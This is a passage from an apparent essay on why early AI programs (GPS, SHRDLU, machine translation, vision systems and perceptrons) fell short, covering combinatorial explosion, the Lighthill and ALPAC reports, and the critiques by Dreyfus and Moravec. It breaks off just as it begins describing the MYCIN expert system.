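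They acknowledged that this left a gap in their theory. Their account of problem solving started once a person had a representation of the problem, and they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers about where the representation came from. Ernst and Newell had already written a conference paper on the subject, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). Laird and Rosenbloom likewise list the need for a programmer to formulate each problem as a weakness of GPS.

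GPS still had work to do once it had the description. Simon and Newell defended this claim by pointing to people who solve several chess problems or logic proofs in a row. These people already have the representation after the first one, but the later ones are still difficult. This argument seems right, but it defends GPS only as a solver of stated puzzles, and most of the work that Simon expected machines to take over does not come in that form. An executive who is asked why a factory is losing money has to decide which facts matter before searching for anything.

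John McCarthy later used the missionaries puzzle to show how much a description leaves out. Someone given the puzzle might suggest walking upstream and crossing by a bridge. The usual wording doesn't rule this out, or specify that the boat has oars and doesn't leak. People know which of these possibilities to ignore. GPS didn't need this knowledge because the programmer had already left those possibilities out.

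### Combinatorial explosion

Even with a good description, a program could run out of time. A search with b choices at each of d steps has about bᵈ paths to examine. The table shows the number of paths when there are ten choices at each step.

| Steps | Paths | Time at a million paths a second | Time on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10⁶ | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 9 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes | 1 second |
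| 12 | 10¹² | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years | 12 days |

The faster machine gets only three steps further in the same time. In general, if a machine can search d steps, one that is 1,000 times faster can search d′ steps, where

bᵈ′ = 1000 × bᵈ, so d′ = d + log_b(1000)

The gain is about ten steps when b is 2, three when b is 10, and slightly under two when b is 35, which is roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position. Success on a short problem is therefore a poor guide to performance on longer ones. When b is 10, a program that solves six-step problems in a second would take a million times as long on twelve-step problems, even though it looks as if it needs only a somewhat better computer.

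The early researchers knew this and expected rules of thumb to deal with it. Reducing the number of choices does help far more than speed. If a rule cuts ten choices to two, a search of 12 steps shrinks from a trillion paths to 4,096. Simon and Newell illustrated the point with a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5

There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters. But the right-hand column gives 5 + 5, so T must be 0, with 1 to carry. Working through the most restricted columns this way fixes six letters without guessing and leaves only six possible arrangements of the last three. Many people solve the puzzle within ten minutes.

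Such rules depend on the structure of the particular problem. As Simon and Newell noted, this one doesn't eliminate the guessing from every letter puzzle, and it is no help with chess. Rules of thumb can also discard the right answer, so a rule that works well on short problems may be nearly useless on long ones. If a rule keeps the correct choice 95 per cent of the time, independently at each step, the solution survives a search of 10 steps about 60 per cent of the time, but a search of 50 steps only about 8 per cent of the time.

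Faster computers may still eventually solve a hard problem. If their speed grows by a constant factor each year, the depth they can search grows by a constant number of steps each year. This was enough for chess, where a standard method of ignoring moves that cannot affect the result can reduce the effective number of choices per move from about 35 to about 6. With 6 choices, a machine a million times faster can look nearly eight moves further ahead. But chess is a favourable case, because its rules are fixed and a program can estimate who is winning without playing to the end.

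### What the theory of NP-completeness added

In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook made the limit more precise. He considered a class of problems called NP, for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning that the time grows only as some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Checking one choice is easy, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible choices. With 100 variables, a machine that checked a billion choices a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

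Cook proved that a fast method for satisfiability would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp identified 21 of them, including versions of practical problems such as scheduling jobs and packing items into a limited space. After years of trying, nobody had found a fast method for any of them. Because a fast method for one would have yielded a fast method for all, each failure was evidence that the others had no fast method either. The early work on reasoning faced the same difficulty, because a formula in the Logic Theorist's kind of logic is a theorem exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. A fast general method for proving these theorems would therefore have yielded a fast method for every problem in NP.

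Even so, people often read too much into the theory. Most experts believe that no fast methods exist for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. The theory also concerns the worst cases, and many cases in practice are much easier. Programs now routinely solve satisfiability problems from chip design with many thousands of variables. In scheduling, a timetable that is close to the best may also be good enough.

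NP-completeness limits people as much as machines. Nobody finds the perfect schedule for a large factory by thinking about it. So NP-completeness may explain why no program could be a perfect general reasoner, but not why machines failed at things people do easily, like following a conversation. People must avoid the search somehow, and they seem to do so largely by knowing things.

### SHRDLU and its blocks

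By 1971 Minsky and Papert had drawn a similar conclusion, writing that a world of toy blocks and a world of children's stories suited their studies better than the traditional puzzles, games and theorems. A program could hold and use a good deal of knowledge about such a small world, or microworld.

The most impressive result was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It controlled an arm in a simulation, above a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could type an instruction to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it in the box. SHRDLU worked out what "it" referred to, moved anything that was in the way, and carried out the instruction. It could explain an earlier move by naming the goal the move served. A user could also define a new word, such as "steeple" for a certain kind of stack, and SHRDLU could then build a steeple.

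SHRDLU combined grammar, meaning and planning in a way no earlier program had. It translated a phrase like "a red block" into a small procedure that searched its records for an object that was a block and was red. If the grammar allowed two readings, it could check which one matched the objects on the table. For example, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" might refer to a pyramid that is already on the block or to a block that is already in the box.

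This worked because the records listed every object on the table, with its shape, size, colour and position, and the program's world contained nothing else. Winograd could tell SHRDLU which blocks he owned, and it would answer questions about them, but owning was just a label on a block. The program had no information about buying, lending or stealing, so it could not have worked out that someone who sells a block no longer owns it. Adding that knowledge would have required facts about money, promises and people, each of which depends on more facts. Nobody managed to extend SHRDLU from blocks to ordinary conversation by adding such facts.

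Adding knowledge also made the search problem worse. In the 1960s many researchers hoped to give a general theorem prover a large collection of facts and let it deduce whatever was needed. But the program could try to combine each new fact with all the others, so every addition increased the number of choices at each step. A program with enough facts to answer most questions could spend its time on irrelevant deductions. SHRDLU avoided this because Winograd had written its knowledge as procedures for particular jobs, but that made the program harder to extend.

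Winograd later criticised the pressure to produce good demonstrations. He thought it had led the field to build Potemkin villages, programs with too little behind them to work more generally. Danny Hillis, who arrived at the MIT laboratory as a student in 1974, remembered an explosion of activity followed by disappointment within a few years. "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that," he recalled in a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes.

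### Translation from Georgetown to ALPAC

Machine translation had gone through the same sequence earlier, but with a customer waiting for the product. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program in New York that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences. Many were about chemistry, and others were about subjects such as politics and law.

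The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. One rule reversed the order of two words, so that the Russian equivalent of "general major" became "major general". Under others, the program chose between two English translations of a word by checking a code attached to a neighbouring word. The organisers had selected the sentences in advance and designed the vocabulary and rules to handle them. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machine translation in important fields of several languages might be achieved in five years, or perhaps three.

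This was a demonstration, in the terms used for medical scans, and it supplied almost no evidence about how the program would handle unseen cases. A larger dictionary would have let the program accept more sentences, but it would also have given each word more possible meanings. If ten words in a sentence have three translations each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and six rules are not enough to choose well among them.

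Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who was one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, argued in 1960 that the difficulty was fundamental. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. An English reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen. A translator usually has to know this too, because few other languages use the same word for a playpen and a writing pen.

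The grammar allows either meaning of "pen", and no simple rule based on the surrounding words picks the right one. A reader can choose by knowing that toy boxes are larger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel concluded that no existing or imaginable program could work out the meaning. When others replied that a machine could have an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, he answered that the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite, since they can infer new ones whenever they need them.

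He showed that translation needs knowledge of the world, but his conclusion that machines could never have that knowledge was too strong. Nobody at the time could supply it by writing it down, and he was right that fully automatic translation of high quality was not close. But his argument did not rule out a program acquiring the knowledge in another way, and language models trained on vast amounts of text now usually translate such sentences correctly.

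The US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation by the time it asked for an assessment. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, published its report in 1966. The committee defined machine translation strictly, as producing useful text without a human translator or editor, and found that nobody had translated general scientific text by that standard. Existing systems needed people to correct their output, which the committee found removed most of the savings. It called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

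The committee also asked whether the government needed machine translation, and found no shortage of human translators. It was judging task automation as well as capability, and might have rejected even a much better program because human translators were not very expensive. It recommended spending on basic research in linguistics and on tools to help translators, such as automatic glossaries. Critics complained that the committee had looked almost entirely at the American government's need for translations from Russian, and that other users might have accepted rougher results. That is a fair objection to the funding advice, but it doesn't make Dostert's forecast any more accurate.

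### The Lighthill report and the replies

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded academic research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review AI as a whole. In his 1973 report, he divided the field into advanced automation, which aimed at practical machines, and the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Between them he placed a "bridge" category, mostly building robots and general-purpose reasoning programs. He saw value in the first two categories, although their results had often been disappointing. He thought the bridge had largely failed, and that without it there was little reason to treat AI as a single field.

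Lighthill's general explanation was that researchers had not faced up to combinatorial explosion. He thought the problem arose as a program's store of knowledge grew, as well as when its searches got longer. A program that has to consider facts in pairs has 4,950 pairs to consider if it holds 100 facts, and about 50 million if it holds 10,000. The number of larger groups grows much faster. He observed that the successful programs avoided this by using a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow problem. Chess programs, for example, had reached the level of a good club amateur by relying on what chess players already knew. He therefore did not see these successes as evidence that a general reasoner was on its way.

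This is a strong argument against a program that combines its facts blindly, and it fits the history of GPS and the theorem provers. It is weaker as a claim about machines in general, because people know far more than 10,000 facts and don't think more slowly with each one they learn. So there must be some way of organising knowledge that avoids the combinatorial explosion, and Lighthill gave no reason to think a machine could not use it.

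McCarthy replied in a review published in 1974. He wrote that AI researchers had recognised combinatorial explosion from the beginning, which is true, since the Logic Theorist was an attempt to overcome it. But Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions are hard to explain unless they thought the problem was largely under control. McCarthy's objection to the three categories is more persuasive. He argued that AI studies the structure of problems and of methods for solving them, which is a subject in its own right whether or not it explains the brain or produces useful machines.

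He also conceded that the field had serious faults. Much of its work, he wrote, suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something no computer had done before and publish a paper saying so, often without clearly explaining how the program worked or what general mechanism it illustrated.

Donald Michie had more at stake, because he led the machine intelligence group at Edinburgh, whose robot, Freddy, was the sort of project Lighthill had in mind. He defended robots as a way of testing whether theories of perception, planning and action worked together. When he, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973, Michie could point to Freddy's ability to assemble a toy car from a heap of wooden parts. This showed that the research was producing results, but it did not answer Lighthill's main question, because the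 car and its parts were another small world that the researchers had chosen.

The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. In the United States, Congress had required the Defense Department's research agency to concentrate on work with a military purpose, which hurt basic research, but the computer scientist Nils Nilsson recalled that hopes for practical applications kept overall funding up. Much of the money went to programs that, like the successful ones Lighthill had described, stuck to a narrow problem that specialists already understood.

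## Why the vision programs could not see ordinary scenes

SHRDLU did not need vision to locate its blocks, because its records already listed their positions. A robot has to work out positions from a camera image, and in the summer of 1966 MIT's AI group began writing programs to do this. Papert (1966) planned the work in stages in *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo of 7 July.

### The Summer Vision Project

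The goal for July was to analyse pictures of balls, bricks and cylinders. The objects would not overlap, each face would have a single colour or texture, and the background would be plain. In August the group would move on to more complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a list of known ones. The programs would work in a chain:

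1. Measure the brightness of each point through three colour filters, and calculate colour and texture from the measurements.
2. Join neighbouring points with similar surface properties into regions, and record each region's size, position and neighbours.
3. Go back to each region in finer detail and trace its outer boundary.
4. Divide the boundary into straight and curved pieces. The side of a cylinder, for example, has two parallel straight lines and two parallel curves.
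5. Compare these descriptions with models of known objects.

In a popular story, repeated in the xkcd web comic *Tasks*, Minsky told a couple of undergraduates to make a computer identify the objects in a scene and expected them to finish by the end of the summer. The memo shows a larger team with a narrower aim. Papert assigned work to eleven people and hoped to build "a significant part of a visual system". Leslie Lamport, one of the eleven and later famous for his work on distributed computing, recalls in *Summer Vision Programs* that he spent the summer programming for the project. Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate also on the team, coordinated the meetings. Minsky later told a class that the group had not been so naive, and that he wanted Sussman to bring fresh eyes to the problem. A student who heard him gave this account many years afterwards, but it fits the memo.

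The story is still right that the timetable was far too short. Nearly two years later, the group demonstrated a system that could find blocks on a table and stack them or sort them by size, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Tricky Challenge of Making Machines That See* (1968). *Computer Recognition of Prismatic Solids* (Griffith, 1970) still dealt with how to find the straight edges of flat-faced solids in a camera image, which was roughly the July goal without the balls and cylinders.

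### Recovering solids from line drawings

The later steps of the chain worked better than the early ones. Lawrence Roberts's MIT doctoral thesis had already shown how to get from a line drawing to solid objects (Roberts, 1963, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*). His program turned a photograph into a line drawing, turned the drawing into a list of solids, and could redraw them from any viewpoint.

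The method relied on the geometry of perspective. If a camera looks along the Z axis and its image plane is at distance f, a point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the picture at

x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z

Doubling X, Y and Z leaves x and y unchanged, so a cube looks the same as one twice as big and twice as far away. Roberts needed extra assumptions to choose between them. He gave the program models of a few simple solids, and it calculated how to stretch, turn and move a model to best fit the lines in the drawing. It accepted the model if the remaining error was small. Roberts then determined each object's distance by assuming that it rested on the ground or on another object.

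Adolfo Guzman, another member of the summer team, found a way to separate objects without models of them. Guzman-Arenas (1968), in *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene*, describes a program called SEE, which took a line drawing and grouped its regions into objects. It looked mainly at the points where lines meet:

- At a fork, where three lines meet like a Y, SEE linked all three regions around the point.
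- At an arrow, where three lines meet like an arrowhead and its shaft, it linked the two regions on either side of the shaft.
- At a T, one object usually hides part of another, so SEE counted the junction as evidence against linking the region above the bar to the regions below it.

A drawing of a cube shows three faces that meet at a fork in the middle, which gives each pair of faces one link. Each inner edge ends in an arrow at the outline, which gives the two faces beside that edge a second link. SEE merged regions that had two strong links between them, so it reported the three faces as one object. A single accidental link between two touching cubes would not join them. Further rules handled weaker evidence.

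SEE correctly separated some complicated piles of blocks, including blocks that were partly hidden. But Guzman also showed that the lines alone could never determine which objects a drawing shows. In any drawing where every line separates two regions, each region could be the base of a pyramid that points directly away from the viewer, with its other faces out of sight. A drawing of a cube could show three separate pyramids. People never see it that way, and SEE's rules were meant to capture the interpretations people prefer. The rules sometimes failed even on blocks. In one case, adding a block to a scene that SEE had analysed correctly made it miss a cube.

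Both methods also needed a good line drawing. Roberts called the program that produced his drawings the most restrictive part of the system. Guzman's program took a line drawing as its input, and in 1968 he said the programs for removing shadows and finding missing lines were unfinished.

Roberts had seen a similar gap in earlier work on recognising printed letters. In a passage that Guzman-Arenas quotes, he recalled that many people had expected that work to be a first step towards general pattern recognition. He thought the many attempts, including his own, had not led very far because flat shapes drew attention away from the geometry of solid objects. Success with line drawings of blocks also turned out to be a poor first step, because in an ordinary scene a program has to find the lines itself.

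### How a chain of rules breaks

*1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes a scene that should have been easy, with three dull white cubes against a dark background and a single lamp lighting them from one side. Griffith measured the brightness at 1,000 points along each of several lines across the picture. The brightness still changed for at least six reasons: the outer edges of the cubes, highlights along their nearer edges, the reflection of one cube in another, the crack between two cubes, a spot of dirt, and shadows.

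A simple program might draw a line wherever the brightness changes by more than some threshold. If the threshold is low, the program also draws lines around dirt and shadows, but if it is high, the program misses the faint edge between two faces of an object that receive nearly the same light. No single threshold avoids both mistakes, because a shadow can produce a much larger change in brightness than a real edge.

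Now suppose that the cigarette packet from Papert's August list is standing on a patterned tablecloth, partly behind a cup, with a lamp to one side. A chain like his could go wrong in several ways:

- Texture: the letters on the packet and the pattern on the cloth form hundreds of small regions, none of which is the face of an object. Blurring the picture to remove them weakens the real edges as well.
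- Shadow: the cup's shadow splits the front of the packet into a light region and a dark one. The shadow also creates new junctions where it crosses the packet's edges, and rules like Guzman's would treat these as evidence about which regions belong together.
- Clutter: where the cup and the packet are equally bright, the boundary between them disappears and the two merge into one region. Elsewhere, the edges of unrelated objects happen to line up and look like a single edge.
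- Occlusion: the cup hides one side of the packet, so the visible part of its front is no longer a rectangle. Part of its outline is really the outline of the cup, and it does not match any stored model of a packet.

Small error rates compound in a crowded scene, as they do in a long search. A program that finds each edge 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, finds every edge in a scene with 200 edges only about 13 per cent of the time. A missed edge need not ruin the result if later steps can recover from it.

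In Papert's plan and most others, each step mainly used the previous step's output. Minsky and Papert concluded that this was the basic mistake. The early steps need information that only the later ones can supply. For example, a program often has to know what an object is to tell whether a line is the object's edge or a shadow, but it is looking for lines in order to identify the object.

Their remedy was to let later steps send guesses back for checking. If the line between two faces of a cube is missing, the faces merge into a six-sided region with an inward-pointing corner. No cube has a face like that, so the program can suggest a line from that corner and then look closely for it in the original picture. Checking a few dozen suggested lines takes far less work than searching the whole picture for every faint edge. Griffith had a program that worked this way. Another program, ERASER,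 removed many shadows by comparing the brightness of regions and looking at how their boundaries met.

This was a real improvement, but the suggestions depended on telling the program that the scene contained only blocks. With that assumption, Manuel Blum could reconstruct many of the inner edges of a pile of rectangular blocks from its outline alone. The same rule would be useless for a crumpled shirt. Minsky and Papert wrote that a program with no information about picture frames would produce chaos when given a room with a picture on the wall. To handle ordinary scenes, somebody would have had to write such knowledge for thousands of kinds of object and specify when each piece applied.

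People are also poor sources for these rules. A logician can explain the steps of a proof, but Minsky and Papert observed in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) that people can say very little about how they see. We feel we take in a whole room at once, though most of it is out of focus at any moment. Because seeing takes no noticeable effort, it gives us few clues to how much work it involves, which may help explain why researchers underestimated the problem.

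### Robots in prepared rooms

Robots made the difficulty harder to ignore, because a wrong description led to a wrong movement. In 1968 Minsky and Papert expected to demonstrate, within about a year, a machine that looked at a structure of children's blocks and built a copy. Their laboratory managed it in 1970, so the forecast was only slightly early, but it covered only blocks. Minsky was more cautious about the wider question. He told MIT Technology Review in 1968 that the group did not like to predict how far existing ideas could take AI, though a year earlier he had forecast that most of the problem would be solved within a generation.

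Shakey, the mobile robot that *Life* described so freely, had a camera, a range finder, bump sensors and a radio link to a computer in another room. Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute ran it in a few rooms that contained little except large, plain blocks and wedges. Dark baseboards made it easy to find where the walls met the floor. In one demonstration, Shakey had to push a block off a platform it could not climb. It computed a plan to push a ramp up to the platform, roll up the ramp and push the block off.

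This was impressive planning, and the robot could recover when a movement went slightly wrong. But the researchers had removed most of what makes an ordinary room hard to see. Shakey's success was much stronger evidence that a robot could plan with a good description of its surroundings than that it could get such a description in an office with patterned carpets and coats over the chairs.

### Learning to see: the perceptron

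Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron offered a way to avoid writing all these rules by hand. He first ran it in 1958 as a program on an IBM 704 computer, according to the newsletter Turing Post. In a press demonstration, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 attempts. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Later perceptrons would supposedly recognise people and call out their names. The machine Rosenblatt later built had 400 light sensors and about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to IEEE Spectrum.

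In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input x by an adjustable weight w and adds up the results. It answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

After each wrong answer, it raises the weights of the active inputs if the correct answer was "yes" and lowers them if it was "no". If some set of weights gets all the training examples right, this procedure will eventually find one, but such a set may not exist.

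The standard example is "exclusive or" (XOR). Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the perceptron should say "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. The four cases require:

- neither input is 1: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first is 1: w₁ > θ
- only the second is 1: w₂ > θ
- both are 1: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. This contradicts the last line, so no amount of training will help.

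Adding one unit that looks at both inputs and responds only when both are 1 solves this problem, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is above 0 exactly when the inputs differ. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert asked how much of a picture such units would have to look at in general. They called a perceptron "of order k" if each unit looks at no more than k points, and proved that some patterns need a higher order as the picture grows.

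XOR is the two-point case of parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd. Parity does not depend on where the black points are, so if any perceptron of order k can compute it, one can do so with equal weights for all units that take input from the same number of points. Its total is then a polynomial in the number of black points, of degree at most k. For a picture with three points, the total must be low for 0 black points, high for 1, low for 2 and high for 3. The polynomial therefore crosses the threshold three times, so its degree must be at least 3. In the same way, a picture with 400 points needs a unit that takes input from all 400.

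Parity is a strange test of vision, because people cannot tell at a glance whether a page has an odd number of dots either. Other results in the book are more relevant to ordinary scenes. Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece requires a perceptron whose order grows with the picture. A perceptron of order 3 can recognise that a lone figure has no dents or holes, however large the picture is. But clutter was a problem for perceptrons too, since Minsky and Papert reported that very few such abilities survive when the picture contains other figures or noise.

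The proofs apply only to a machine that adds up evidence from fixed units, each looking at a limited part of the picture. A network with several layers of adjustable weights can compute parity, but in 1969 nobody had a practical and widely known way to train one. Back-propagation, which later became the standard method, works out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error, and it became popular only in the 1980s. The book therefore showed that the perceptron of 1958 could not do what the newspapers had promised, but it did not rule out that other learning machines could.

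### How far away the computers were

Suppose someone had given the MIT group the design of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Training it took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, by a widely used estimate. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. One pass through the network takes about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions, and learning from the result about triples the work. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, which gives a total of about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

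The group's main computer in 1966 was a PDP-6, which could carry out about 250,000 simple instructions a second. Counting each operation as one instruction, the training time would have been

4.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 2.5 × 10⁵ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹² seconds

or about 60,000 years. The real figure would be higher, because multiplying took the PDP-6 longer than a simple instruction and the calculation leaves out the time spent moving data. If the speed of computers at a given price doubled every two years, cutting 60,000 years to a month would take about 39 years, until around 2005.

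Using the trained network would have taken much less time, about an hour and a half per picture. But AlexNet's 60 million adjustable values would not have fit in the machines' memory. Even after the group added a second processor, its machines shared only 2¹⁸ words of memory, or about 262,000. A single colour picture at the size AlexNet used contains about 150,000 numbers, which would fill more than half of that memory at one number per word.

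The roboticist Hans Moravec approached the question from biology. He estimated in the 1990s that the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

By this estimate, the retina is 4,000 times as fast as the PDP-6, which would have needed over an hour to do what the retina does in a second. The estimate assumes that the retina's work is equivalent to what the vision programs do, which is uncertain. It also covers only the first stage of vision, since the brain does the rest.

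Both comparisons show that the methods of 2012 were out of reach in 1966, but not that a faster computer would have been enough. Minsky and Papert doubted that fast special-purpose hardware for the early steps would help much, because their programs spent about as long on the later steps. Even infinitely fast hardware for the early steps would only have roughly halved the total time, and the programs would still have had no good way to tell a shadow from an edge.

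The amount of computing needed also depends on the method. Researchers at OpenAI found that by 2019 a better-designed network could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the computing. That would cut the PDP-6's task from 60,000 years to nearly 1,400. The task would still be hopeless, but the reduction shows that 60,000 years is not a fixed measure of how hard vision is.

The largest omission is labelled data. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into categories. IEEE Spectrum notes that even after computers had become much faster, neural networks lacked enough digital data for most uses until the web and digital cameras supplied it. At one byte per number, AlexNet's training pictures would take up about 180 billion bytes. The MIT group stored its files on IBM 2311 disc packs, which held about 7.25 million bytes each, so it would have needed roughly 25,000 packs to hold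 the pictures.

Labelling the pictures would have been easier than collecting them. At ten seconds each, 1.2 million pictures would take one person about 3,300 hours to label, which is less than two years of full-time work. But first someone would have had to find more than a million varied photographs on paper or film and scan them one at a time.

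## Rival explanations of the failure and the expert systems of the 1980s

The programs of the 1960s failed on long problems and cluttered scenes, but people disagree about why. Some blame a mistaken idea of how people think. Others blame slow computers, a lack of knowledge in the programs, the wrong kind of machine, or researchers who had reasons to exaggerate. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting because each cause calls for a different remedy. Companies tried one remedy in the 1980s, spending heavily on programs filled with specialists' knowledge.

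### Dreyfus and the idea of thought as calculation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a brother, Stuart, who worked with computers at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert through Stuart to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) concluded that the research rested on a false assumption about thought.

Dreyfus found the same history in game playing, problem solving and translation, where quick success on simple tasks gave way to slow progress, while pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. In 1960, a researcher whose program proved school geometry theorems wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. A reviewer praised one of the program's proofs as something the greatest mathematicians had missed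 for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

Dreyfus thought researchers stayed optimistic because they assumed that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps like a computer's. He described three human abilities that seemed not to work this way:

- Fringe consciousness is awareness of things we are not attending to. A chess player in one of Newell and Simon's studies began by noticing that a rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus asked why, if the player had found the rook by a fast unconscious search, he would then switch to a slow conscious one.
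- Telling the essential from the accidental means seeing what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned logic proofs by ignoring minor changes to a formula. But they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves, before the program started.
- Tolerance of ambiguity means making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" asks for something different from a child in a crowd than from a colleague at a nuclear test.

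Dreyfus also considered the objection that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain obeys physical laws. He accepted this, but replied that the possibility of a simulation does not show that thinking proceeds in steps, because a liquid settling into equilibrium does not solve the equations that describe it. He added that nobody knew the brain's equations, and that solving them would take far too long.

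Dreyfus's best-known argument is against an early AI anthology's definition of progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) credits the name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy, to Bar-Hillel. The climber does get closer to the moon, but he can climb no higher than the top of the tree. His height so far is little help in judging whether his method can take him the rest of the way.

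Seymour Papert wrote the longest reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), in which he accused Dreyfus of getting his facts wrong and of treating the difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs as limits on all programs. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the time and predicted nothing. That is true of his sentence about chess, but he also wrote in the same report that the limit of progress seemed near.

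Papert had a better argument about horse racing. Dreyfus had pointed out that a machine could never check every fact that might decide a race, such as whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod, so it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that any person will also sometimes do worse than another. A machine can match human judgement without considering everything, because people do not consider everything either.

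Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read the report. He then concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded, and often misrepresented Dreyfus when they did. In his view, Dreyfus wrote loosely about what a "digital computer" could not do when he meant one running the kinds of programs then in use.

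That reading is a little generous, because although Dreyfus's criticism fit the programs of his day, he also underestimated what digital computers could do. He wrote that major progress in everyday language and perception would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and he hoped for non-digital machines in the long run. Digital computers now translate ordinary prose and recognise faces. Dreyfus had also expected searching through possible moves to achieve little in chess, but Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by this method.

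### Too little computing power

Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times their capacity could do. But the field's leaders did not think they were short of computing power. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but said it was still possible. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

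John McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Hans Moravec, whom he advised at Stanford, came to the opposite view while working on robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's main computer was far too slow even to judge distances from pairs of images in real time. He made his case in a May 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*.

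Moravec apparently thought that human-level intelligence would require about a million times more processing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply from McCarthy's computer files, expresses doubt that even a billion times more would be enough with the ideas of the day, and suggests that existing computers could reach that level if someone programmed them well enough.

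Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that computing power had doubled every two years in the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and then every year. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, and at those rates the twentieth came around 2001. No program could yet reliably name the objects in ordinary photographs, so McCarthy was right that speed alone would not be enough, though he was wrong, at least for vision, that existing machines were fast enough. In the essay *ripples and puddles*, Moravec allowed that the idea that existing machines were fast enough could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

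Moravec also noticed that AI researchers' computers stayed at about one million instructions a second for several decades, because laboratories mostly used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. This helps explain why vision and robotics were still struggling in the 1980s, but not why the reasoning programs failed. Because of combinatorial explosion, even a millionfold increase in speed would have extended their reasoning by only a few steps.

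### Too little knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who had moved to Stanford, thought the programs' reasoning was good enough but that they contained too little knowledge. From 1965 he worked with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others on DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It did well because chemists had supplied rules about how molecules break apart, which eliminated most of the possible structures. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power came mainly from the knowledge of its subject built into it.

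If so, the remedy was to interview specialists and write down what they knew. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on blood infections, shows how such an expert system reasoned. It had about 500 rules, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. Here are three simplified rules in its style:

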